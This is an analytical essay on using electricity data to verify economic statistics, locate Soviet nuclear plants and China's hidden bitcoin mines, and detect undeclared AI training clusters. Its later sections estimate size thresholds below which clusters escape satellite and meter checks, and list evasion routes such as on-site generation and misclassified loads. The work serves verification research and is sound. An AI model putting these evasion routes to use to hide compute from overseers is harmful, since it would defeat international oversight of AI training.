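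Later revisions to the data have weakened the energy half of Rawski's argument. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Energy Intensity Data in China* (2010), statisticians raised the figure for energy use in 2000 by 6.3% after one economic census and by another 5.3% after the next. These revisions alone would shrink Rawski's 12.8% fall to about 2% if the 1997 figure had stayed the same. Much of the apparent fall came from unreported output at coal mines that had officially closed. Electricity use grew by nearly a fifth over the same three years, which fits the official GDP figures fairly well.

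This doesn't prove that the official figures were right. Movshuk (2002) examined two other reasons to doubt them: political pressure on local officials to report high growth, and outdated methods that understated inflation. Statisticians calculate real growth by subtracting inflation from growth in money terms, so understating inflation overstates real growth even when every company reports its sales honestly. Electricity data can't distinguish between these two problems.

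### Provinces and their leaders

Electricity works better as a check when analysts compare provinces with each other, because a national change in efficiency or weather affects all of them. Wallace, a political scientist, subtracted growth in electricity use from GDP growth for 30 provinces in each year from 2000 to 2009. He expected the gap to widen when a province changed its party secretary or governor, since officials hoping for promotion have most to gain from a good GDP figure then. He assumed they would not alter the electricity figures, because few people look at them.

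The gap was about one percentage point wider in years with a change of leader. This difference stayed near one point when Wallace controlled for industrial growth, income per person and the size of the service sector. In quarterly data for 2001 to 2008, which used electricity production instead of consumption, it was 1.2 to 1.6 points. Wallace notes that an extra 1.5 points could turn a middling province growing at 10% into one of the best performers.

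The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Three of Wallace's four annual estimates are significant only at the 10% level, so each could be due to chance. A new leader might also speed up real spending on things that use little electricity. Wallace tested the most likely candidates, services and construction, and neither removed the effect. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, later used machine learning to estimate a plausible growth rate for each place and measured falsification by how far the reported rate exceeded it. The statistics bureau has calculated provincial GDP itself since 2019, so local officials may now have less room to do what Wallace described.

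China's provinces exaggerated their output, so their totals added up to more than the national figure, and the National Bureau of Statistics adjusted for this when it calculated national GDP. In 2019 the economists Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song argued that the exaggeration grew after 2008 but the bureau's correction didn't grow with it. They re-estimated output from value-added tax records and from indicators that local officials find harder to alter, including electricity use. By their estimate, official national growth was too high by nearly two percentage points a year in the period up to 2016.

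### Weights from night lights

Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin reached almost the opposite conclusion about some of the same years. They used satellite measurements of light at night to judge how much weight each part of the Li Keqiang index deserved. Satellites photograph each place between about 8:30 and 10 in the evening, and each square kilometre gets a brightness from 0 to 63. Clark and colleagues added up these values within each of 27 provinces or groups of provinces for each year from 2004 to 2013.

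Clark and colleagues assume that errors in the light readings, which come from weather and ageing satellites, are unrelated to errors in official figures, which come from misreporting and statistical methods. If so, any correlation between growth in bank loans and growth in lights must arise because both follow real income. They could therefore regress growth in lights on growth in electricity, rail freight and loans together, and use the relative sizes of the coefficients as weights. A one-point rise in growth went with a rise in the growth of lights of 0.153 points for electricity, 0.035 for rail freight and 0.275 for loans, which gives them weights of 33%, 8% and 59%.

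With these weights, the index put growth in the last quarter of 2015 at 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.1% to 9.2%. The official rate on the same scale was 6.6%. The equal-weighted index gave 6.3%.

Of the proxies, electricity fits the assumption worst, because lamps run on it. A town that puts up more street lights increases both its electricity use and its night-time light without getting any richer. When Clark and colleagues assumed that the whole link between electricity and lights was of this kind, electricity's coefficient became negative, loans became even more important, and the estimate of growth rose further.

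The high estimate comes almost entirely from loans, which kept growing in 2015 while rail freight collapsed. But a bank can lend a struggling company money to repay an old loan, which raises lending without adding production. According to The Economist's *How to measure China's true economic growth* (2023), Clark and Pinkovskiy, with Jeff Dawson, later suggested replacing loans with a measure of the money supply, because bank credit figures had not captured a government crackdown on lending outside the banks.

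Clark and colleagues converted their index into a growth rate by fitting it to official GDP growth from 2005 to 2012, so any exaggeration in the official figures for those years would have carried over into their estimate for 2015. Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song could detect such exaggeration because they had a separate measure of the level of output from tax records. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest, although they can't both be right about 2015.

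### Trading partners and smooth figures

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco have mostly defended the official figures, at least on the timing of booms and slowdowns. Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel responded to press claims in 2012 that officials were hiding a slump in *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures* (2013). They combined Li's three indicators into one index and built a second from figures such as air travel, new floor space and consumer sentiment. They estimated how each index had moved with GDP from 2000 to the third quarter of 2009, then predicted growth through 2012.

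For the third quarter of 2012, the indexes predicted a slightly larger slowdown than officials had reported, and for the fourth quarter they predicted faster growth than the official figure. Neither difference was statistically large. Other countries' data on their trade with China, which Chinese officials can't edit, also roughly matched the reported slowdown. Fernald and colleagues say their method would not reveal a persistent overstatement of growth.

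In *Is China Fudging its Figures?*, Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015) used trading partners' records of exports to China from 2000 to 2014 to judge which Chinese statistics tracked the economy best. They found that GDP became much more informative after 2008. The index that fitted best combined electricity, rail freight, raw materials supply and retail sales, and adding GDP helped only a little. Their later version, *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (2019), uses eight indicators and again leaves out GDP. In *Verifying China's COVID-19 Recovery Using the FRBSF China CAT*, Beauregard, Fernald and Spiegel (2020) applied a similar index to the pandemic. The index fell to 6.4 standard deviations below trend in the first quarter of 2020 and was within 0.1 standard deviations of trend by the third, which supports the official account of a fast recovery.

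Imports are a good measure of when Chinese demand rises and falls, but a weaker measure of how fast services grow, since a haircut or a hospital visit needs few imported goods. An index measured in standard deviations from trend also doesn't show whether the trend is 5% a year or 3%.

*Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?* (Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu, 2016) uses household food spending instead of electricity to check the official figures. Households spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer, and surveys from any one year show how fast the share falls with income. If the share drops faster from year to year than official income growth would predict, households must be getting richer faster than the statistics show, and official inflation must be too high. By this method, official figures understated consumption growth in the 1990s and overstated it in the 2000s.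 The result for the late 1990s contradicts Rawski, who thought growth was a fraction of the official rate.

Several sources now support the idea that China's official growth figures are too smooth. CSIS's *Measurement Muddle* notes that official growth rates vary much less than private estimates but are not much higher on average. Smoothing would also explain why Wallace found the widest national gap between electricity and GDP growth during the financial crisis. By early 2009 electricity production was 10% lower than a year before, while official GDP growth had only slowed to 6.8% in the last quarter of 2008. Heavy industry was hit hardest, so some of that gap was real, but a statistics office that understated downturns would produce the same pattern.

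Growth estimates for late 2015 differed widely by method. The official growth rate for the third quarter was 6.9%. Clark and colleagues collected the private indexes in the table, and the last two rows are their own estimates.

| Method | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use (up 0.5%) with an elasticity of 1.09 | All of 2015 | 0.5% |
| Lombard Street, which recalculates inflation | Third quarter | 3% |
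| Barclays and Capital Economics, mixed indicators | Third quarter | 4.8% to 5.5% |
| Li Keqiang index, equal weights | Fourth quarter | 6.3% |
| Li Keqiang index, night-light weights | Fourth quarter | 8.2% |

Few people believed the first row. Steel and cement were in a slump while services kept growing, and electricity use tracked steel production. That autumn Li wrote that the government would pay closer attention to jobs, incomes and the environment, according to CCPIT's *'New Keqiang index' highlights income level and environment* (2015).

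Lowy Institute's *Li Keqiang index dead, long live new Li Keqiang index* also links doubts about the index to the growth of services. The Economist, however, argues that a gradual fall in energy use per unit of output does not harm the index, because an analyst can still learn from departures from the trend. It blames the pandemic, which hurt shops, airlines and property far more than industry, electricity use and rail freight. The Economist is right about a steady trend, but the elasticity in official data was 0.46 in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.00 for the full year. An analyst would need many years of data to tell a new trend from the effect of a mild winter.

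### New loads in 2025 and 2026

Economists still disagree about recent growth figures. In June 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve Board argued that other indicators gave little sign that recent growth was overstated. In December 2025, the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that the economy had grown by 2.5 to 3% that year, around half the official rate. It attributed the slower growth mainly to a fall in investment.

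Electricity data mildly support the official growth figure. Electricity use rose 5.0% in 2025, so Rhodium's estimate would mean it grew 1.7 to 2.0 times as fast as GDP, well above even the 1.36 of 2024. That is hard to reconcile with a slump in construction, which should have cut demand from steel and cement plants. However, the statistics bureau's narrower monthly series for electricity output rose only 2.2%, which would support Rhodium's estimate.

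New kinds of demand make a high elasticity more believable than it would have been ten years ago. In the first quarter of 2026, electricity use by services grew by 8.1%. Internet data services (up 44%) and electric vehicle charging and battery swapping (up 53.8%) together accounted for 55.4% of that increase, according to Xinhua. The rest of the service sector therefore contributed 3.6 of the 8.1 percentage points.

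Services use about a fifth of China's electricity, so these two loads accounted for about 0.9 points of the 5.2% growth in national electricity use. With an elasticity of 1, an analyst who counted all electricity use would estimate GDP growth 0.9 points higher than one who subtracted these loads. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of a change of provincial leader in Wallace's study.

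Charging electric cars makes electricity use a less reliable measure of growth because it mostly replaces petrol. A taxi driver who switches to an electric car uses more electricity to carry the same passengers, without adding to the value of the rides. Data centres do add to GDP, but not in any fixed proportion to their power use. A cluster that trains a model for a year uses a great deal of electricity before the model earns anything. The output may also appear in a different province, because a data centre in Inner Mongolia can serve a company whose sales count in Beijing. In comparisons between provinces, Inner Mongolia would then look as if it were understating its growth.

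An analyst can easily subtract the published national figures for both loads before making the estimate. This only partly corrects for computing, because the internet data services category leaves out many data centres. Few provinces publish the figures regularly enough for an analyst to make the same correction there.

### Why one cluster would not show up

Someone looking for an undeclared cluster could also compare electricity growth with GDP growth. A hidden cluster uses electricity without adding much to declared output, so electricity use in its province should grow faster than GDP. Wallace and Rawski were looking for the opposite pattern, and few economists would find this one suspicious.

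A single cluster is much too small for the method to detect in provincial data, just as it is in the national totals. An average Chinese province used about 334 TWh in 2025, so a 174 MW cluster running at full load would add less than half a percentage point to its electricity growth. By a rough calculation from the standard error on Wallace's annual estimate, the gap between a province's GDP growth and electricity growth typically differs from his model's prediction by about four points. Shifting the gap by twice that amount would take about 18 such clusters starting up in an average province in the same year. Even in Hainan, which uses only about 50 TWh a year, one cluster would add three points, which is within the usual variation.

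Comparing electricity use with declared output works much better for a single company. If the cluster's owner registered it as an electronics factory and paid 0.6 yuan per kWh, its annual bill would be about 900 million yuan. If such factories normally spent 2% of their sales revenue on electricity, that bill would imply sales of about 45 billion yuan a year. A tax office that found only a tenth of that in declared sales would have good reason to inspect the building. This check requires the company's electricity bill and tax return, which foreign analysts don't have.

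## Earlier searches for hidden loads on state-run grids

In the late 1950s, American intelligence analysts worked out how much power reached the Soviet Union's secret uranium plants without access to Soviet meters. After 2021, Chinese authorities looked for illegal bitcoin mines on grids whose meters the state controlled. The Americans had much less information but got a better answer, mainly because they were measuring a few enormous plants, while the Chinese authorities were looking for many small sites.

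### The Urals grid in a magazine photograph

The Soviet Union put its nuclear industry in closed cities, built in dense forest and left off its maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*. It also treated the power system of the Urals, where several of these cities stood, as secret. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967), a declassified article from the CIA's journal, describes how Lowenhaupt and a colleague got around this secrecy.

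In August 1958 Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the power supply of the Boston area, showed Lowenhaupt a photograph in the Soviet magazine Ogonëk of the Urals grid's control room. A diagram of power stations, transmission lines and substations covered one wall. Soviet censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges.

Reeves worked out that one long board represented a hydroelectric station near Perm, because the lines leaving it matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. British engineers had visited two other power stations in 1957 and counted five generators at one and eight at the other, and he found boards with the same numbers of symbols. He identified the other boards in the same way, using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs.

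Some of the best evidence came from Soviet publications celebrating the grid. A book for the fortieth anniversary of electric power in the Urals gave the length of a new 220-kilovolt line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from the line's starting point. It ended well short of Sverdlovsk, at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant. American camera balloons had also photographed the strips cut through the forest for power lines, and the width of a strip suggested how many lines it held.

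In April 1959 Reeves put the supply to Verkh-Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. Three months later an American U-2 spy plane photographed the plant. Analysts compared his figure with another estimate from photographs, rather than metered data, and concluded that it was only about 10% too high. The U-2 pictures also showed most of the substations he had deduced.

The size of the Verkh-Neyvinsk plant made its load much easier to find. CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) estimates that the Urals had about 6,500 MW of power capacity, so the plant took roughly 15% of it. A 174 MW cluster would take less than 0.5% of the average load of an average Chinese province. CIA economists were trying a different method, subtracting what ordinary customers used from an estimate of all the power generated in an area. If ordinary customers used 4,000 MW, a 5% error in that figure would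 be 200 MW. That would be tolerable for Verkh-Neyvinsk but larger than the 150 MW that Reeves estimated for the plutonium reactor site at Kyshtym.

Reeves also began with a list of known or suspected nuclear sites, so his success is weak evidence that he could have found an unknown one. From the grid, the analysts could tell that one of the sites, near Nizhnyaya Tura, drew up to 100 MW in a place with no obvious need for it, but not what the power was for. The site turned out to be a factory and store for nuclear weapons.

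### From megawatts to uranium

Lowenhaupt explains the interest in power by saying that a plant's output of fissionable material is "directly proportional" to the power it consumes. This holds for an enrichment plant as long as the technology stays the same. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb normally needs about 90%. A gaseous diffusion plant pumps uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through faster, so the gas becomes a little richer in it at each barrier. The pumps run day and night and use nearly all the plant's electricity.

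Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which account for the amount of uranium processed and how far the plant enriches it. The calculation is:

Output in kilograms = energy used ÷ (energy per SWU × SWU per kilogram)

A diffusion plant that draws 1,000 MW all year uses 8.76 TWh. American diffusion plants needed about 2,500 kWh per SWU, and it takes about 193 SWU to make a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium if the leftover uranium still contains 0.3% uranium-235. At those rates, the plant would make about 18,000 kg a year. If the leftover uranium contained only 0.2%, each kilogram would take about 227 SWU and output would fall to 15,400 kg. Early Soviet plants used about 600,000 kWh per kilogram, and at that rate the plant would make 14,600 kg.

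American analysts knew how efficient American enrichment plants were but had to guess the efficiency of Soviet ones. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls expecting that good aerial photographs of an enrichment plant would quickly reveal its use of power and cooling water. Specialists instead needed months to interpret them, because Soviet engineers had used their own designs. An analyst who used the efficiency of Nvidia chips to assess a site full of Huawei chips would make the same kind of error.

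Nonproarchive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarises a declassified American estimate that the Soviet Union had made the equivalent of 76,000 kg of weapon-grade uranium-235 by mid-1961 and would reach about 285,000 kg by mid-1966, an increase of nearly 42,000 kg a year. At 2,500 kWh per SWU or the early Soviet figure, making that much by diffusion would take 2,300 to 2,900 MW all year. The American analysts counted two diffusion plants and a probable third near Lake Baikal, so the power supply made a forecast of this size at least plausible.

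### When centrifuges broke the conversion

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union opened its first industrial centrifuge plant for enriching uranium, at the Verkh-Neyvinsk complex. A modern centrifuge plant uses about 50 kWh per separative work unit (SWU), a fiftieth of what gaseous diffusion needs. Early Soviet centrifuges were less efficient but still used far less electricity than diffusion. Western analysts seem to have learned only late in the Cold War how far the Soviet Union had switched from diffusion to centrifuges.

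The Soviet Union enriched uranium with both gaseous diffusion and centrifuges for about three decades, so even an exact figure for a site's power use would not have been enough to work out its output. Suppose that centrifuges ten times as efficient as diffusion used a tenth of the power at a 1,000 MW site. They would do slightly more than half of the enrichment, and an analyst who assumed the whole site used diffusion would estimate about half its true output. If a 1,000 MW site that used only diffusion switched entirely to centrifuges and kept its output the same, its load would fall to 100 MW, and the analyst might conclude that the plant had nearly closed. Uncertainty about when Soviet plants upgraded their equipment is still the main source of uncertainty in reconstructions of how much they produced.

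Power data became almost useless for finding small enrichment plants once centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion. Making 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, takes about 4,800 SWU. A diffusion plant that did this in a year would draw an average of about 1.4 MW, but a modern centrifuge plant would draw about 28 kW, about what two dozen American homes use.

AI chips are also becoming more efficient, but more slowly and mostly in public. At 40% a year, a fiftyfold improvement would take nearly 12 years, and Nvidia publishes the speed and power draw of each new chip to help sell it. The closest equivalent to the Soviet centrifuge would be a much more efficient chip that a government designed and made in secret. Even then, the owner might use the improvement to train larger models instead of cutting the cluster's load.

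### China looks for bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses to win newly issued coins. Analysts now measure their total guessing speed, the hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s), or 10¹⁸ guesses a second. Cheap power made China the world's largest mining country until 2021. Provinces began closing mines that spring and summer. In September, 11 national departments issued a joint notice against mining, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

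Chinese authorities used grid companies to search for Bitcoin miners. Hashrate Index's *Chinese Officials Make New Efforts to Shut Down Bitcoin Miners* reports that State Grid told its provincial branches to remove miners from their grids, and that the energy authority reminded grid operators to scan for mining. State Grid did not need a court's approval or the miners' cooperation, unlike EIA, which had to drop its survey of American miners. The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) describes government agencies and state-owned companies looking for abnormal electricity use and tracing internet addresses.

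The grid companies have not said much about what they counted as abnormal. A flat, round-the-clock load at a home, a school or a workshop that makes little would be an obvious sign. State Grid staff have published a similar method for another illegal business, indoor cannabis farming. In *基于居民用户用电行为分析的室内大麻种植检测*, 毛, 陈 and colleagues (2022) compare the rhythm of a household's electricity use with the regular rhythm of a farm. They simulated a farm's load in a laboratory and tested the method on data from Irish households. The test showed that the method could rule out ordinary homes, but not how many real farms it would find.

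Most published results from searches for cryptocurrency miners are small. In June 2021, authorities in Sichuan, which has a lot of cheap hydropower, said they had found 26 suspected mining projects, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021). They promised to close the ones they could confirm, so some of the 26 may have been other businesses.

In Jiangsu, officials found miners using 260,000 kWh a day behind 4,500 internet addresses, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Discovered More Cryptocurrency Miners Stealing Electricity*. That is an average load of about 11 MW across all the miners found, or 2.4 kW per address, roughly the draw of a single mining machine. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions. Zhejiang's government counted 183 mining operations that used public resources. The province's internet regulator ran the investigation,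 according to The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies* (2021).

These results are weak evidence that meter records can reveal hidden loads, because Jiangsu counted internet addresses and Zhejiang's inquiry came from an internet regulator. Grid companies may have found many more mines, but outsiders cannot calculate a success rate without figures for how many sites the companies flagged and how many of those inspectors confirmed.

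### How mines escaped the meters

Some mines never appeared in the grid company's records. In June 2021 Yunnan, another province with a lot of hydropower, told officials to clean up mines that bypassed the state grid by buying electricity directly from power stations, according to Fortune (2021). Small miners also made deals with existing factories, as The Block describes. The factory and the mine would then share one meter, and a few hundred kilowatts of mining machines may look to the grid company like an added night shift.

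Other mining projects posed as cloud computing businesses or data centres to escape supervision, according to Huanqiu's article. In June 2022 Shanghai's economy and information technology commission ordered the city's data centre operators to check their own sites for mining and sign pledges not to allow it. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. The commission would have had less need for pledges if the grid company could tell from its meters which data centres contained mines.

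Some of the people sheltering crypto mines worked for the state. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) describes the miners that Zhejiang and Jiangsu found inside public institutions. Ouyang's *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (2021) reports that in November 2021 a spokeswoman for the national planning agency named mining by state-owned organisations as one of the agency's main targets.

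The most serious known case involved Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province. *12 states have taken action to curb cryptocurrency mining* (Xiong, 2021) reports his arrest and the accusation that he had encouraged companies to mine cryptocurrency. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for taking bribes and abusing his power. According to the court, the mining company he supported used about a tenth of the city's electricity for several years, and he had officials falsify reports and reclassify the company's electricity use to hide the mining.

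### The mining that survived

The best evidence that China's search missed a great deal of Bitcoin mining comes from mining pools rather than the power system. Most miners join these pools, which combine the work of many machines and share the rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collects location data from several pools. Its *Bitcoin mining* (2022) found that China's reported share of the world's hashrate fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22% in September.

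Estimates for later years come from Hashrate Index, which belongs to the mining company Luxor. Luxor combines data from pools, sales of mining machines and the use of different firmware, the software built into the machines, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). The 2025 row below comes from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), and the 2026 rows come from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

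The last column gives a rough estimate of power in megawatts, calculated by multiplying exahashes per second by the machines' energy use in joules per terahash (10¹² guesses). The estimates use 50 joules per terahash for 2021 and 2022, and 20 to 30 for the later rows.

| Date | China's share | Hashrate in China | Approximate load |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | 1,500 MW |
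| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 EH/s | 2,000 MW |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | 2,900 to 4,400 MW |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12% | 120 EH/s | 2,400 to 3,600 MW |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | 2,300 to 3,500 MW |

Five years after the ban, illegal mining in China probably still draws about 2,300 to 3,500 MW, as much as 13 to 20 clusters of 174 MW each. Hashrate in China has nearly quadrupled since September 2021, but the load has only roughly doubled because mining machines have become more efficient. An estimate for 2026 that assumed 2021 efficiency would put the load at about 5,800 MW.

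Philpot attributes the 8% fall in China's hashrate over the past year to enforcement in Xinjiang. That is possible, since the US hashrate rose by 7% over the same period. But in the latest quarter, China's hashrate fell by 4% while the world's fell by 6.3%, mostly because mining had become less profitable, so recent figures don't show much effect from enforcement.

TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) argues that mining in China moved off the grid after the crackdown. No public data show where in the country it happens, but people who trade mining machines have repeatedly mentioned Xinjiang. Most surviving mines probably buy directly from power stations, have a subsidy or steal their electricity, because mining at ordinary industrial prices would lose money. In mid-2026, miners earned a little over $30 a day for each petahash per second (10¹⁵ guesses a second).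 At 20 to 30 joules per terahash, they would lose money if electricity cost more than about 4.4 to 6.7 cents per kWh. An ordinary Chinese factory paying 0.6 yuan per kWh is paying over 8 cents.

The public evidence doesn't show whether mines survived because State Grid's meters failed to reveal them or because people who knew about them didn't close them. Local officials may know about a mine and leave it alone, or a grid company may report it to someone who does nothing.

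### Locating miners by internet address

The sudden return of Chinese mining in September 2021 is suspicious because miners could hardly have found or built hidden sites for 30 EH/s of machines in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many had kept running and made their connections appear to come from abroad. The miners probably used virtual private networks (VPNs) or proxy servers, which pass on traffic under their own internet address. After the first shock had passed, they seem to have felt safe enough to use proxies inside China.

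Some machines certainly stopped. The world's total hashrate, which anyone can estimate from how quickly new bitcoin blocks appear, fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, less than a third of its level before the ban. Daily estimates are noisy, but miners can't distort this total by using false addresses.

IP addresses had misled the researchers before. One pool's data showed an implausible amount of mining in Zhejiang, so they divided that province's share among the others in proportion to their existing shares. In the data to January 2022, Germany had 3.06% of the world's hashrate and Ireland 1.97%, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. Ireland's share would have needed about 185 MW, nearly a quarter of what all Irish data centres drew in 2024, so Ireland's metered electricity statistics could be used to check whether mining on that scale took place.

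The sample is also limited. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance says the pools that provide data cover between 32% and 38% of the world's hashrate, and that most of them were once headquartered in China. The pools send only averages for each country or region, which protects miners' privacy but prevents the researchers from checking addresses. The published sample ends in January 2022. The researchers note, however, that a distant proxy delays a miner's results and costs money, so miners have a reason to use nearby servers unless they fear the authorities. The data are therefore least reliable after a ban, when an observer most needs them.

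Luxor uses a mixture of evidence, so VPNs are less likely to distort its estimates. But machines can pass through several countries before anyone plugs them in, and Luxor has to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

An IP address is better evidence when it belongs to an organisation's own network. Jiangsu could trace addresses to particular public institutions because outsiders can't easily send traffic through, for example, a university's network. Tracing addresses would not help much in finding AI training clusters, because a cluster can run for months without an outside connection, while a mining machine has to contact its pool constantly.

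### What changes for an AI cluster

Under an agreement to limit AI training, a government would have to find companies that break the rules on its own territory, as China tried to do with miners. State Grid would help with that search. Other governments would also want to know whether that government was hiding a cluster of its own, as the Soviet Union hid its uranium plants, and State Grid might help hide it. Foreign analysts would then be closer to Reeves's position, although they now have satellite images and Chinese grid companies still write proudly about new substations.

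Cryptocurrency miners can scatter their machines, since a thousand 1 MW mines earn as much as one 1,000 MW mine with the same equipment. Splitting a training run across a thousand sites would slow it badly with ordinary methods. A large training cluster is therefore more like Verkh-Neyvinsk than like China's surviving mines, and much easier for the grid company to notice.

However, a data centre is a far more ordinary building than an enrichment plant. Reeves could identify the nuclear sites partly because they had large substations that no city needed. China has many legitimate computing sites, and a new one in Horinger or Ulanqab would attract little suspicion. Bitcoin machines also have no other practical use, so inspectors who find them know what they are for, but an inspector who found AI chips would still need evidence from the chips or the owner's records that they were training a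 model.

Local officials might have more reason to shelter an AI cluster than a mine, since computing centres bring investment and fit national policy. Xiao's case shows that one official can change how a city classifies a very large load. But a cluster that needs tens of thousands of scarce chips would involve suppliers and engineers outside the city, any of whom could reveal it.

Bitcoin's total computing power, or hashrate, is publicly recorded. Without that record and the mining pools' data, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt that China's mining ban had worked. AI training has no comparable record, so if a government searched for undeclared AI clusters and missed most of them, there would be no worldwide total to show it.

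## How small a cluster can be found, and who must cooperate

Most detailed plans for checking an AI agreement use electricity data. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, compare eight such plans. Five include monitoring power consumption to find hidden computing sites, and six include satellite images. The plans differ on where to measure power and whose permission that would require.

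### What the plans want measured

Wasil and colleagues suggest that one country could first get another's grid data through espionage or measure activity on the grid with its own devices, then use the energy figures to estimate computing operations and compare the result with the agreed limit. They warn that coarse readings may catch only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economists who used energy data to question China's growth figures. Those economists studied whole provinces or the whole country, where a single cluster's electricity use would be too small to notice, so the precedent supports checking a government's totals much better than finding an individual cluster.

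Scher and Thiergart also propose "power accounting" at known sites. An inspector works out how much power the declared chips should draw and compares that with the actual load. If the declared chips should draw 110 MW and the meter reads 150 MW, the owner has to explain the other 40 MW. The method works poorly if a building mixes old and new chips or also holds ordinary servers, because many combinations of equipment could then produce the same reading.

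*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six largely independent layers of checks, none of which depends on grid records. One layer uses sensors next to the chips to record signals such as power and temperature. Inspectors would then look for declared work that runs too slowly or uses too much power, since either could mean that the chips are also doing something else. A precise version might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. The paper treats satellite images and visits to suspect sites as supplements that a determined violator could get around.

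The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies much more on monitoring the grid. Inspectors would visit sites with unusually high power use, possibly including every aluminium smelter, to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring "very useful" for international checks on clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only "somewhat useful" for a government searching its own territory. They give it no rating at 1,000 or below. The domestic rating is probably lower because a government has better tools at home, such as compulsory declarations and police powers, and so needs meter readings less, even though it can get them far more easily than a rival can.

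### Detection limits by size

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the cluster size below which each detection method stops working. The table gives their ratings for satellite images and electricity records. A searcher can use the electricity records only if the utility cooperates.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate load | Other sites with a similar steady load | Satellite images | Electricity records | Either method, if the owner is hiding the site |
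|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines | Work | Work | Partly works |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Data centres, paper mills, chemical plants | Work | Partly work | Fails |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Fail | Partly work | Fails |
| 100 | 100 kW | Millions of mid-size businesses | Fail | Fail | Fails |

A 10 MW site can be found mostly by its cooling. Its computers need only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but a 10 MW site typically has a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital. A 100 kW cluster fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning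 units, and its appearance and load are like those of any other small business.

The 10 MW limit is less firm than the table suggests. It comes from one study, Clymer's satellite classifier, which showed that 10 MW sites can be detected but did not establish how small a site a better search could find. Intelligence agencies may already be able to find smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb for power also fits only the newest Nvidia sites. A 10 MW site could hold about 5,000 to 6,000 H100s, or 3,400 to 4,000 H100-equivalents of the Huawei chips at Horinger. The smallest Chinese clusters found by a search that detects every 10 MW site would therefore have less than half the computing capacity of the smallest American ones. If chips improve by 40% a year, a 10 MW site with the newest chips will hold about 27,000 H100-equivalents in three years.

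Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. For example, the utility may have no record of a cluster's electricity use if the owner generates power on site. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and don't consider how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

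How much the gap matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. At 35% of peak speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need a little over two years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so a cluster that size could not easily match the largest known runs. But the draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which the same cluster would reach in under two days. A 1 MW cluster would take about 17 days, or 12 by Scher and colleagues' estimate, which corresponds to about 50% of peak speed. Electricity records could help enforce a ban on runs as large as Grok 4's, but they would be nearly useless on their own for a limit of 10²⁴.

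### Why most alarms would be false

Even above 10 MW, a search would produce many false alarms. A large country could plausibly have 1,000 steady loads of that size, including smelters, mills, cryptocurrency mines and data centres. If five of them were undeclared training clusters, the search would have to distinguish those five from the other 995.

Suppose also that a test of load profiles flags 90% of the clusters and 5% of the other sites. On average it would flag 4.5 clusters and about 50 other sites, so only about 8% of the flagged sites would be clusters. A second test with the same error rates, applied to the flagged sites, would leave about four clusters and 2.5 other sites. About 62% of the remaining sites would be clusters, and inspectors would have six or seven sites to visit instead of 54.

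The general formula uses odds, the ratio of clusters to innocent sites:

Odds after a test = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

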